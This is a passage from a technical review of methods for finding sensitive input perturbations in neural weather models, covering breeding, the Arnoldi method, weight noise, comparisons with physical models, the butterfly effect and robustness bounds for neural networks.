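### What the Arnoldi method found in Pangu-Weather

Winkler and Denhard tested the method on the version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts 24 hours in one step. They perturbed temperature and wind north of 35 degrees, at the model's 13 pressure levels and near the surface, about 13 million variables in total. For each day from December 2024 to February 2025, they took a weather state from the German Weather Service and started from eight patterns of Gaussian noise. Twelve loops at an amplitude of 500 produced a 96-dimensional space. This takes 96 perturbed forecasts and a control run, the same number as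 breeding eight vectors for twelve rounds. Storing the 96 vectors in Float32 takes about 5 gigabytes.

Winkler and Denhard show a spectrum of 96 singular values for 15 January 2025. The leading value is well above the rest, and just under a third of the values exceed 1. The small values are less reliable. They fall in steps eight values wide, the size of the block, so part of the pattern comes from the search rather than the network. Winkler and Denhard recommend using only the leading vectors.

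They then compared the growth of the singular vectors with that of random noise, averaged over the three months. Pangu-Weather strongly damped the noise in the first 24 hours, and it took about four days to return to its original size. The singular vectors grew from the first step, so whether this network amplifies or damps a perturbation of a given amplitude depends on the perturbation's direction.

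This is good evidence that the method finds growing perturbations, but noise is a weak baseline. After 48 hours, the noise had turned into patterns that resembled the initial singular vectors. Two rounds of breeding would have rescaled those patterns to full size, so the experiment doesn't show that the Arnoldi method finds faster growth than breeding. Comparing the two methods at equal amplitude and with the same number of forecasts would settle this.

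The vectors were also less varied than one might expect from their number. The three leading vectors grew only slightly more than vectors much further down the list. Winkler and Denhard attribute this similar growth to the small search space, which limits how diverse its patterns can be.

They found that the first and seventeenth vectors both put most of their temperature perturbation near the surface and most of their wind perturbation into the jet streams, and that both affected the same features of the circulation in somewhat different ways. Perpendicular vectors can overlap like this. For example, a wave and the same wave shifted by a quarter of its wavelength are perpendicular, but both disturb the same stretch of the jet stream. A tester who wants perturbations with different consequences should also compare the output changes, including where they occur.

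The choice of region affects what the search can find. In a global test for 14 January 2025, the perturbations gathered in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres and vanished from the tropics, although nothing constrained them to do so. A tester interested in tropical forecasts would have to restrict the search to the tropics.

Because the search builds on the network's own outputs, it can miss the most sensitive direction by a wide margin. Suppose a network with 150,000 inputs and as many outputs responds to only one input pattern, which it amplifies 100 times into a perpendicular output pattern. The first forward run turns the noise into that output pattern. The second run returns zero, because the network doesn't respond to its own output. Only the original noise overlaps with the sensitive pattern, by about 1/387, so the largest gain the method finds is about 0.26 instead of 100. Power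 iteration with backpropagation finds the right direction in one round.

A weather model is a less extreme case because its outputs resemble its inputs. But its singular vectors still change shape as they grow, so the Arnoldi method can still underestimate the largest gain. Using more starting patterns and more loops reduces this error, and a neural weather model runs fast enough to make this practical.

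The amplitude can also be too large. Winkler and Denhard take it as a warning sign if the computed vectors don't grow from the start of the forecast.

### Changing the rescaling rule

Rescaling a perturbation by a single number does not change its direction. A different rescaling rule of this kind can therefore keep bred vectors distinct only if the response depends on the perturbation's amplitude. In the linear range, the vectors collapse under any such rule.

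Pazó and colleagues proposed measuring the perturbation with the geometric norm, the geometric mean of its absolute values:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\prod_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^{1/n}$$

The rest of the breeding algorithm stays the same. With two inputs, the perturbations (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a geometric norm of 1, but their Euclidean lengths are 1.4 and 10. A concentrated perturbation therefore gets a much larger Euclidean length than an evenly spread one. This matters in the 128-site toy atmosphere, where bred vectors are strongly concentrated.

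Pazó and colleagues interpret the diversity and accuracy of the resulting bred vectors as a sign that the vectors fill a narrow cone around the leading Lyapunov vector. The ensemble dimension also fluctuated less over time for most values of its average. They cite 2008 forecast experiments by Primo and colleagues, in which the norm improved error and spread, but call those results preliminary.

The geometric norm is convenient for networks whose inputs have different units. Changing the unit of one variable multiplies the norm of every perturbation by the same constant, so it doesn't change which of two perturbations counts as larger. But a single entry of exactly zero makes the whole norm zero, and the rescaling then divides by zero. This can easily happen in a neural weather model, for example if the code clips humidity at zero in both runs, so the tester has to leave such entries out.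 Averaging the logarithms of the entries is also safer than multiplying millions of small numbers, because the product would round to zero.

The ensemble bred vectors of Balci and colleagues instead share one rescaling factor, set by the largest member:

$$\delta_i\leftarrow A\,\frac{d_i}{\max_j\|d_j\|}$$

where $d_i$ is the output difference of member $i$ and $A$ is the amplitude. This takes no extra forward runs.

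Balci and colleagues tested the rule on Lorenz's three-variable system and on a simplified model of ocean circulation. They report that it ranks the members by size and is less prone than ordinary breeding to spurious results at large amplitudes. In their tests, ordinary bred vectors were also sensitive to the size and pattern of the starting perturbations. The first few ensemble bred vectors gave a clear picture.

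The ranking is useful, but the rule doesn't prevent collapse. For small perturbations, each member turns exactly as in ordinary breeding. The slower members can also become too small to measure. In the toy network, a perturbation of 0.01 along the third axis shrinks tenfold per round compared with one along the first. After five rounds its size is $10^{-7}$, which Float32 can barely add to an input near 1. The result also depends on the norm, because the norm determines which member is largest.

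### Adding noise to collapsed vectors

Giggins and Gottwald accept that bred vectors collapse and make varied copies of the result. Their stochastically perturbed bred vectors multiply each entry of a bred vector $b$ by its own random factor and rescale the result to the amplitude $A$:

$$b'=A\,\frac{(I+\Xi)\,b}{\|(I+\Xi)\,b\|}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Xi$ is a diagonal matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The tester does this once, after breeding has finished, so it takes almost no computation. Entries near zero stay near zero, so the copies are active in the same places as the original.

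In experiments with the one-scale toy atmosphere, Giggins and Gottwald set $s$ to 1.25 and averaged the results over 2,500 forecasts. They used five bred vectors on the ring of 40 sites and ten on the ring of 128, and both added and subtracted each one. At realistic amplitudes, the noise raised the ensemble dimension from 1 to 3.9 out of a possible 5 on the smaller ring, and from 1 to 6.6 out of 10 on the larger.

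The forecasts on the ring of 40 sites also improved. Their error was lowest at an amplitude of 0.1, which matched the typical error in the starting state, and the spread was close to the error. With ten members, the ensemble's average forecast was almost as accurate as that of a 41-member Kalman filter ensemble.

The method failed on the ring of 128 sites, where each bred vector is active in one small region. The starting state contains errors all around the ring, but the method can't perturb sites outside that region, because multiplying an entry near zero by a random factor leaves it near zero. The ensemble still had a lower forecast error than ordinary bred vectors, but its spread was too large in short forecasts and too small in long ones, and the true state often lay outside the ensemble. Raising the amplitude enough to correct this made the forecasts much worse. Giggins and Gottwald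 also tried adding noise outside the active region, but the amount required almost masked the bred vector.

Concentrated perturbations were an advantage in Giggins and Gottwald's earlier experiments with two scales. The researchers applied noise only to the 288 fast variables, not the 12 slow ones. The fast variables quickly settle into a state that fits the slow ones, so noise confined to the active regions produces several plausible versions of the same large-scale weather. At small amplitudes, the ensemble dimension rose from 1 to about 12 out of 20, and it couldn't go much higher because the original vectors had only about 12 active sites.

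The same papers test a control that makes these forecast results harder to interpret. "Random draw" bred vectors come from control states unrelated to the current one. (In the two-scale version, only their fast components come from unrelated states.) These vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and aren't adapted to the current state, yet their average forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the noisy copies in all three systems. Better forecasts therefore don't prove that an ensemble contains the network's sensitive directions. Consistent with this, Almeida and colleagues found that smooth random noise did about as well as breeding in neural weather models.

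For finding sensitive directions, the noisy copies have a clear drawback. If a bred vector has many active entries, the typical cosine between a copy and the original is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

which is 0.62 for $s=1.25$. Two copies of the same original have a typical cosine of 0.39. Suppose a 150,000-input network has singular values of 100 and 90, and all the rest are 0.1. If the search has collapsed onto the first direction and its pattern involves many inputs, each copy has a gain of about 62 and almost no component along the second direction. The ensemble dimension is high, but the direction with a gain of 90 is still missing.

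Adding fresh noise in every breeding cycle is better in this respect, because the network filters the noise. Greybush and colleagues did this with small random perturbations in 2013. In the toy network, each breeding cycle reduces the second component to 0.9 of its size relative to the first, and the third component to 0.1. If each cycle also adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to both, the second component levels off at a typical size of $0.1/\sqrt{1-0.81}=0.23$, while the third stays at 0.10. Noise therefore builds up in the more sensitive of the two directions. The tester still has to separate that direction from the first, for example by orthogonalising.

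Giggins and Gottwald caution against extrapolating from their toy atmospheric model to real forecast systems. Neural weather models, in which small-scale perturbations grow weakly, would be a natural next test.

### Perturbing the weights

An ensemble can also vary the network instead of the input. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, multiplied a trained network's weights by random factors:

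$$\tilde W=W\odot(1+s\,\xi)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one, $\xi$ contains independent standard Gaussian numbers and $s$ is typically a few hundredths. Each ensemble member draws its own random factors once and keeps them for the whole forecast. The method needs no training, and a 15-day forecast takes one to two minutes per member.

They perturbed the weights of GraphCast, an SFNO, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS, and scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than past weather statistics. Ten days ahead, the perturbed AIFS scored 0.22 and the other three perturbed networks scored between 0.12 and 0.17. AIFS-ENS, a related network trained to produce ensembles, scored 0.26.

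No setting worked for all four networks. The best results came from perturbing Aurora's encoder, AIFS's decoder, all of GraphCast's weights and only the ten coarsest wave patterns in the SFNO. A new network therefore needs its own tuning.

Keeping the same altered weights throughout a forecast can also shift values across the whole map in the same direction. In GraphCast, the spread of the map-wide average after ten days was 3.2 times what its error justified. Starting each member from a different weather state reduced the ratio to 1.9.

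Adamov and colleagues also measured how much of the spread came from the weights and how much from the starting states. The weights alone produced 8 to 17% of the combined ensemble's variance six hours into the forecast, and 86 to 97% after ten days. The two sources complement each other, so an ensemble that needs realistic spread at all forecast lengths should probably include both.

Weight noise addresses errors in the model, however, and doesn't reveal further sensitive directions in the input. Suppose we make twenty copies of the toy network, alter the 10, 9 and 1 in each Jacobian by about 1%, and run a search on each copy. The first entry will almost certainly still be the largest, so all twenty searches will return the first axis and miss the second. Separately trained networks, such as the 29 SFNOs of Mahesh and colleagues, differ more and may have different leading directions. Comparing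 those directions would show how far the result depends on training, but each network could still have a second sensitive direction that the search missed.

If a tester does combine weight noise with input perturbations, the perturbed run and the control run must use the same altered weights.

### Which repair to use

Adding and subtracting the same vector doesn't introduce a new direction, although such pairs gave collapsed ensembles some spread in Giggins and Gottwald's experiments. Which of the other methods to use depends mainly on whether the tester can backpropagate and whether the goal is to find sensitive directions or make a forecast ensemble.

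| Case | Suitable repair | Extra computation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation is available and the tester wants the $k$ most sensitive directions | Subspace iteration | $k$ forward and $k$ backward passes per round | Memory for $k$ vectors and for backpropagation |
| Only forward runs are possible, and the output can serve as the next input | Arnoldi method | One perturbed run per dimension | Can miss input patterns that the network doesn't produce |
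| Several breeding cycles are already running | Orthogonalise in every cycle | No extra runs | Can miss the leading singular vector, and the result depends on the norm |
| The breeding amplitude is beyond the linear range | Geometric norm | No extra runs | Breaks down if an entry is zero |
| The tester wants to compare how fast bred vectors grow | Ensemble bred vectors | No extra runs | Doesn't prevent collapse |
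| A forecast ensemble has collapsed, and its bred vectors cover the uncertain regions | Multiplicative noise | Almost none | Adds variety without finding new sensitive directions |
| The ensemble has to represent errors in the model | Weight noise or several networks | Tuning or training for each network | Doesn't reveal further sensitive input directions |

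## Checking that a sensitive direction is real

A search returns a direction and a gain, but the gain may come from a coding mistake or rounding error. A tester can check for this by running the network a few more times. Even if the network does amplify the direction, the atmosphere it models may not. Checking that requires an independent reference, usually a physics-based model.

### Checks on the network itself

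The first check is to add the perturbation to the input, run the complete network and compute the gain from the change in the output. In many searches, the reported gain comes from a substitute for this run, such as a product with the Jacobian, the small matrix of the Arnoldi method, or code altered to let gradients through. The new measurement should use the original code, every forecast step and an amplitude that passes the halving test.

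The control is worth running twice because a graphics processor (GPU) can return slightly different outputs for the same input. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, got 20 diverging ten-day forecasts from GraphCast by repeating the run from the same starting state. The difference between two control runs is the noise level. Suppose it is 0.02, and the perturbed output differs from the control by 0.05. With many outputs, the noise and the real response are usually almost perpendicular, so the squares of their sizes add, and the real response is about $\sqrt{0.05^2-0.02^2}=0.046$. If the perturbed run differs from the control by no more than the two control runs differ from each other, the tester has not measured any amplification.

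Next, flip the sign of the perturbation. The two runs together separate the part of the response that changes sign from the part that doesn't:

$$\tfrac12\left[f(x+\delta)-f(x-\delta)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\left[f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)\right]-f(x)$$

If a perturbation raises an output by 12 and its opposite lowers it by 8, the odd and even parts of the response are 10 and 2, so the response is mostly linear. If both raise it by 10, the parts are 0 and 10. The perturbation still affects the output at this amplitude, but the Jacobian would not predict its effect.

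The candidate and the random perturbations should have equal amplitudes in the same norm. If the candidate were just another random draw, it would have a $1/(N+1)$ chance of changing the output more than all $N$ others, so a larger change than all of 99 random perturbations is significant at the 1% level. White noise is a weak comparison in a weather model that damps it, as Pangu-Weather does, so some of the random perturbations should be smooth. Another test is to move the candidate. Baño-Medina and colleagues shifted their perturbation for the storm Xynthia 20 degrees west, and in another test also 25 degrees north, over areas of low sensitivity. The shifted perturbations hardly changed the forecast, so position mattered as well as shape and size.

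A direction can beat random noise without being the most sensitive one. A stricter test is to mix some noise into the candidate, rescale the mixture to the original amplitude, and check whether the gain increases. In the toy network with Jacobian diag(10, 9, 1), a search that stopped on the second axis would find a gain of 9, but the mixture (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a gain of 9.4, so the search hadn't finished. When the network has many inputs, random mixtures rarely contain enough of a better direction to reveal it, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

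Restarts from new noise can all share the same bug, so at least one restart should use another method or another type of processor. If restarts return different directions with the same gain, the largest singular values may be equal. The tester should then compare the planes that several searches span instead of single directions.

Finally, the tester should repeat the measurement at nearby inputs. Suppose an output rises with a slope of 100 over a stretch of input 0.001 wide, and with a slope of 1 everywhere else. A tiny perturbation inside that stretch has a gain of 100, but the steep part changes the output by at most 0.1. At an input 0.01 away, the gain is 1. For a weather model, suitable nearby inputs are different forecast centres' estimates of the atmosphere at the same moment.

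### What a comparison with the real system can show

Suppose a perturbation passes all these checks and grows tenfold in the network. If it also grows about tenfold in a good physical model, the network has probably learned the dynamics behind the growth. If it barely grows in the physical model, a small input error or a deliberate change can spoil the network's forecast for no physical reason.

Conversely, a perturbation may grow tenfold in the physical model but hardly at all in the network. Forecasts from slightly different starting states then stay close together even when the real weather could develop in several ways, which gives the forecaster false confidence. Searching the network cannot reveal this problem because the search returns only directions that the network amplifies. To detect it, the tester has to add perturbations that grow in the physical model to the network's input.

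For an image classifier, human judgement replaces the physical model. The classifier has an extra sensitivity if a change alters its label but not what people see, and it is missing one if its label stays the same when a change turns one object into another.

### Sensitivity maps for cyclone Xynthia

Baño-Medina and colleagues could compare their 2025 result with an earlier one from COAMPS, a physics-based model. In 2014, Doyle and three co-authors had used the adjoint of COAMPS to compute how the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay in a 36-hour forecast of Xynthia depended on the starting state. The 2025 study computed the same kind of map by backpropagating through an SFNO.

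Both maps highlighted a narrow band of moist air, about 40 km wide, running from west of the Azores towards Portugal. Adding moisture there, and removing some on either side, strengthened the winds. The maps also shared an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind west of Portugal. Lengthening the forecast from 24 to 48 hours moved the SFNO's most sensitive areas west, as expected when the weather travels east.

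The researchers added the resulting perturbation, which changed the wind by at most about 1 m/s and the temperature by at most about 1 K. The change in wind energy followed the storm and grew from 5–25 m²/s² after 12 hours to 15–50 m²/s² after 36 hours.

The SFNO's results also differed from those of COAMPS. The SFNO was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere. The researchers know of no physical reason for this and suspect a spurious correlation. The SFNO also depended so strongly on geopotential that this partly masked the other variables, and it changed the surface pressure less than COAMPS did. Its map was coarser, with lower peaks.

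The comparison is qualitative because the two models started from different weather analyses and used different grids and variables. Xynthia was also in the SFNO's training data, though the researchers reasonably argue that this hardly matters because the storm made up only 0.01% of the training samples. The test is still small because it covers only one storm.

Doyle and Lloveras (2026) give broader evidence in their workshop slides, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*. For more than 100 cases at about 48 hours, the sensitivities of machine-learning models and physical adjoints had a correlation of 0.7 or more. Doyle and Lloveras state this result in one line, without listing the cases.

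With a correlation of 0.7, the network's most sensitive direction would have about 70% of the largest possible gain in the physical model, while a random direction in a model with a million inputs would typically have 0.1%. The 70% figure applies when the output is a single number and the maps average close to zero. The physical model's gain along any direction is then its maximum gain multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the physical model's gradient, and the correlation is about equal to this cosine.

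These comparisons stop after about two days because an adjoint describes only linear growth. Doyle and Lloveras also used GraphCast to find the starting changes that would most improve a five-day forecast of Storm Pedro, which hit western Europe in February 2026. Encouragingly, the sensitive patterns tilted with height, as they do in adjoint studies. Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's gradients valid for ten days or more, but adjoints can't be used to check them over that long.

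### A typhoon perturbation in a physical model

The alternative for longer forecasts is to take the perturbation from the network and run the full physical model with it. Pu and colleagues did this for typhoons. They looked for the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP), which Mu, one of the co-authors, introduced with two colleagues in 2003. It is the solution of

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|f_t(x+\delta)-f_t(x)\|_{\text{target}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

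where $f_t$ is the model run for a time $t$, here five days. "Conditional" refers to the limit on the perturbation's size, and "nonlinear" to the use of the full model instead of its Jacobian. If the limit is small enough, the CNOP is the leading singular vector scaled to that limit.

Pu and colleagues searched for a sensitive perturbation by projected gradient ascent on the energy of the forecast change around the storm. They removed patterns smaller than about 200 km from the gradient because FuXi doesn't represent them reliably. They perturbed only temperature and wind, over the western North Pacific and East Asia, and limited the perturbation's energy to 0.4 m²/s², roughly that of the errors in a real starting state.

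They found CNOPs for 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023, none of which were in FuXi's training data, and added each CNOP to the starting state of WRF, a physics-based model with a 15 km grid. Without perturbations, both models forecast these storms well, with average five-day track errors of 272 km for FuXi and 364 km for WRF. In both models, the CNOPs changed the forecast more than random noise, mixtures of the CNOP with noise, or the errors of earlier FuXi forecasts did.

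The shift of more than 1,400 km in FuXi's forecast of Typhoon Chanthu also appeared in WRF, although both unperturbed forecasts had errors below 100 km. In both models, the disturbance formed a pair of opposite pressure anomalies along the storm's track after 24 hours and a train of waves from South China to the North Pacific by day five.

Pu and colleagues also divided three of the perturbations into a storm core, a surrounding ring and everything further out. The core mattered most for Typhoon Chan-hom, and the outer region for Maysak and Chanthu. In each case, the whole perturbation moved the storm much further than any single part, so testing regions separately would have underestimated the effect.

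This is strong evidence that FuXi's growing perturbations also grow in a physical model. Nobody ran the same search in WRF, so the evidence doesn't show that they are the fastest-growing ones there, which the study's claim of "physical optimality" suggests. The random noise was a weak baseline because it had no spatial correlation, but the earlier forecast errors are a more realistic one.

A second network can also serve as a reference, and running it takes less compute than running a physical model. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to find changes to the starting state that would improve a ten-day forecast of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. The changes cut GraphCast's error in the region by more than 90%. They also greatly improved the forecast from Pangu-Weather, which has a different architecture and time step, so the improvement wasn't merely due to a quirk of GraphCast.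 Pangu-Weather's improved forecast was still 3 to 5°C too cool in parts of Washington and Oregon. Both networks were trained on the same dataset, ERA5, so they could share errors that comparison with a physical model would reveal.

### The missing butterfly effect

In physics-based models, very small errors grow rapidly at first, mainly in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, and then spread to larger scales. Each further reduction in the starting error therefore adds less forecast time, and even a nearly perfect starting state gives useful forecasts for only about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

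Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for the butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather. They perturbed forecasts by amounts as large as the estimated errors in today's initial conditions, then by a thousandth of those amounts. They measured the variance of the wind between forecasts, which grows with the square of the amplitude. Over three days, the variance rose by a factor of 2.3 with the large perturbations and 3.1 with the tiny ones. The growth from the tiny perturbations was about five orders of magnitude smaller than in ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based model.

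Amplitude also had little effect on where the growth occurred. Pangu-Weather's two maps of wind variance had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.21 for ICON's. If errors double about once a day whatever their size, making them a thousand times smaller adds ten days to the forecast, and doing it again adds another ten. If the atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, better observations could therefore extend forecasts without limit.

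With the large perturbations, the two models agreed much better. Their maps had a correlation of 0.56, and Pangu-Weather's variance after three days was about half of ICON's. The good adjoint comparisons are consistent with the missing butterfly effect, because growth in a linearised model cannot depend on amplitude.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the test with six networks and with ICON on grids from 2.5 to 80 km. They found that some networks now seemed to have rapid early growth, but that it came from numerical noise.

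| Model | Rapid early growth on a GPU | Rapid early growth on a CPU | Apparent limit of useful forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Not run | Yes | 12–13 days |
| GraphCast | Yes, from noise | Weaker, from noise | 15 days on a GPU, 17 on a CPU |
| NeuralGCM | Yes, from noise | No | 17 days on a GPU, none on a CPU |
| FourCastNet (an SFNO) | Weak, from noise | No | Unclear on a GPU, none on a CPU |
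| GenCast | Weak, from noise | Not run | Unclear |
| Pangu-Weather | No | No | None |
| Aurora | No | Not run | None |

Several signs showed that the differences were noise. In ICON, forecasts differed where it rained, but in these networks the differences covered the map fairly evenly. At small scales, they also stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level real differences would reach. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the rapid growth vanished when the models ran on a CPU. A tester who looked only at the growth rate might have concluded that GraphCast had learned the butterfly effect. Repeating the control run and changing the processor would have exposed the problem.

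Selz and Craig think the training data are the likely cause, because the networks' size and architecture made little difference. The weather analyses used for training contain errors about a thousand times as large as the tiny perturbations. A network that minimises its average error on such data learns to give nearly the same forecast for nearly identical inputs.

The four probabilistic models that Chen and colleagues examined also lacked the rapid initial growth, although their errors did spread to larger scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the faster growth in the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather is the real butterfly effect, and they warn that our understanding of that effect relies heavily on numerical models with known shortcomings. Selz and Craig trust the physical models more on this question, because the networks contradict one another and behave in physically inconsistent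 ways. No experiment can settle the matter directly, because nobody can rerun the atmosphere with one small change.

The missing growth may do little harm to current forecasts. In ICON, the growth rate began to depend on amplitude only when the starting errors fell below about 10% of their present size. Selz and Craig see no sign of harm to everyday forecasts, but they leave open whether the missing growth matters in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over North America.

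*Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. The team used GraphCast for a month to carry an ensemble forward between updates from real observations. The ensemble's spread and correlations were comparable to those of a physics-based model, except near the top of the modelled atmosphere, where spurious correlations made the results worse. Xynthia's unexplained sensitivity was also at upper levels, so testers should be especially suspicious of sensitive directions there.

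### When the spread is right but the directions are wrong

Fluid simulations allow a more exact test than the atmosphere does, because researchers know the equations and can compute the true response to any perturbation. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested networks that imitate a solver for the equations of fluid flow. They took 48 test states of a two-dimensional turbulent flow, made 256 slightly different versions of each, and ran both the networks and an accurate simulation from all of them.

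Most of the networks reproduced the overall spread, and also the number of patterns needed to explain 90% of it. To check whether they were the same patterns, Li and colleagues computed the overlap

$$O=\frac1r\left\|U_{\text{net}}^T\,U_{\text{ref}}\right\|_F^2$$

where the columns of each matrix $U$ are the $r$ leading patterns, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. The overlap is 1 if the two sets of patterns span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if a network's forecasts spread along the first and third axes and the true states along the first and second, the spread and the number of patterns can match exactly while the overlap is only 0.5.

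The overlaps were low for most networks at intermediate forecast times. Limited sampling doesn't explain this, because different sets of 256 runs from the accurate simulation overlapped much more with the reference. The training data came from simulations without observation errors, so Selz and Craig's explanation for weather models doesn't apply either.

In *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, Bonte and Vannitsem (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of real weather from ECMWF's physical model and its neural model, AIFS-ENS. They found that the two ensembles span spaces that overlap only partly, although both represent forecast errors about equally well. This is weaker evidence of wrong directions, because each ensemble has only 50 members and the space it spans depends strongly on that number. Two ensembles from the same model might not overlap fully either.

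Li and colleagues also found that, over the first 32 steps, most networks kept an ensemble of nearby states closer together than the accurate simulation did from the same states. This can lower the forecast error even if each step is less accurate, because earlier errors grow less. Training one network to map noisy inputs to clean outputs improved its forecasts but made it too insensitive to real differences between states.

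The effect on predictions of extreme events was severe. One network's false alarms and misses each amounted to about 41% of the true frequency of intense vortices. Because they cancelled out, the overall frequency it predicted was off by only 0.4%. In another case, only some of a set of nearby starting states led to a lasting intense vortex. Ten of the 11 network configurations predicted none of these vortices. The remaining one predicted all of them, but also gave false alarms about 70% of the time for the states that produced none. These results come from a single type of flow, and they don't show which features of the networks or their training caused the failures.

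## Using the directions to test robustness

A robustness test looks for an allowed perturbation that changes a network's output by more than its users can tolerate. Iterative amplification can prove that such a perturbation exists by finding one. If it finds none, the network may be robust, or the search may have missed one.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose the toy network with Jacobian diag(10, 9, 1) consists of two linear layers, diag(10, 3, 1) followed by diag(1, 3, 1). A search that stops too early, on the second axis, measures a gain of 9. The largest gain is then at least 9, which anyone can confirm by rerunning that perturbation. Every gain that a search measures is a lower bound on the largest gain, and further searches can only raise that bound.

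An upper bound needs an argument that covers all perturbations. The simplest is to multiply the layers' largest gains, here 10 and 3, so no perturbation can have a gain above 30. Researchers call such a proven limit a certified bound. This one is three times too high because the two layers are most sensitive along different axes, and in deep networks the excess can be far larger. So far, the tester knows only that the true value lies between 9 and 30.

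For a classifier, such bounds limit how small a label-changing perturbation can be. Suppose the margin at some image is 2. A search finds a direction along which the margin falls by 10 per unit of perturbation, and a proof shows that it can never fall by more than 30 per unit. A perturbation of size 0.2 in that direction then reduces the margin to zero, and no perturbation smaller than about 0.067 can do so. It is unknown whether any perturbation between those two sizes would also reduce it to zero.

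Passing a test means only that one search, with its particular settings, found nothing. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) compares three search methods on the neural weather model GenCast, with the same limit on perturbation size. The two older methods never produced a forecast of extreme wind or rain, so GenCast would have passed a wind and rain test that used only those methods. The paper's own method produced forecasts of both, with perturbations well below the limit.

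Testing many inputs doesn't rule out failures that the search misses. If a search finds no failure for any of 300 randomly chosen images, we can be 95% confident that the same search would find failures for fewer than 1% of similar images. A better search might still find failures for most of them.

### Why random noise is a poor test

Random noise is a particularly weak search, for the geometric reasons given at the start. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a team from London, Leicester and Edinburgh, proved how weak it is near a flat boundary between two classes. If the boundary is at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the input, and the tester draws noise uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$, the chance that one draw changes the label is at most

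$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. For the small images of CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072. Noise up to five times as long as the smallest damaging perturbation then changes the label at most about three times in $10^{28}$ draws.

For each image, the researchers also used the gradient to look for a small perturbation that changed the label. Where they found one, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The last three columns give the share of these vulnerable images whose label changed in at least one draw.

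| Test images | Vulnerable to a designed perturbation | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), pairs of classes | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
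| ImageNet photographs, VGG-19 | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The noise worked poorly, but much better than the theorem allows. For noise ten times as long as the designed perturbations, the formula limits the success rate of 2,000 draws on CIFAR-10 to about 0.02%, but the measured rate was 41%. Either the boundaries near these images curve, or the designed perturbations were longer than necessary. The second explanation is plausible because the attack tried only one gradient direction per image. If the smallest damaging perturbations were 35 to 40% shorter than the designed ones, a flat boundary could account for the 41%.

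The theorem also assumes that the ratio of $\delta$ to $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. If the tester instead adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to every input, the part of this noise pointing towards the boundary also has standard deviation $\varepsilon$, so the noise crosses the boundary about 16% of the time in any number of dimensions. But its total length is $\sqrt n$ times the distance to the boundary, the same factor Fawzi and colleagues found.

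Sutton and colleagues argue that methods that use random noise to certify robustness need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, $n$, which seems too strong. These methods usually add noise of a fixed strength to every input, so the total length of the noise grows with $\sqrt n$, and they don't have to find a rare failure. They certify a modified classifier, which returns the most common label over many noisy copies of the image. The certificate is valid for that classifier but doesn't cover the original network.

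In the team's CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise during training also barely reduced the networks' vulnerability, even when the noise was large enough to lower their accuracy a lot.

Random noise is a reasonable tool for a different question, namely how large a network's error is likely to get when its inputs are noisy. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to a whole data set many times and record the mean squared error each time. Their robustness measure is the smallest number $\theta$ that this error stays below with 95% probability. For a network that reads handwritten digits, $\theta$ reached twice the normal error when the noise in each pixel was about 15% of that pixel's usual variation. For a network that diagnoses heart disease, $\theta$ was still slightly below twice the normal error when the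 noise was as large as the usual variation of the inputs.

$\theta$, which the two researchers describe as an upper bound, bounds only an average under typical noise. If the squared error at one input in a thousand rises 500-fold and the others don't change, the average rises by only half. A hospital worried about imprecise measurements could reasonably use $\theta$, but it is a poor guide to the worst error that a measurement of the same precision could cause.

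### Weather models

Two studies from 2025 looked for damaging perturbations in neural weather models. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) perturbed FourCastNet's input so that its 24-hour temperature forecast resembled the weather five days ahead. Their perturbation of near-surface temperature over the whole globe was 0.565 times the size of Gaussian noise that the model's developers had found harmless, and one restricted to a patch over South America was 0.105 times the size of the noise. Both changed the forecast considerably, although the forecast inside the patch didn't fully match the target.

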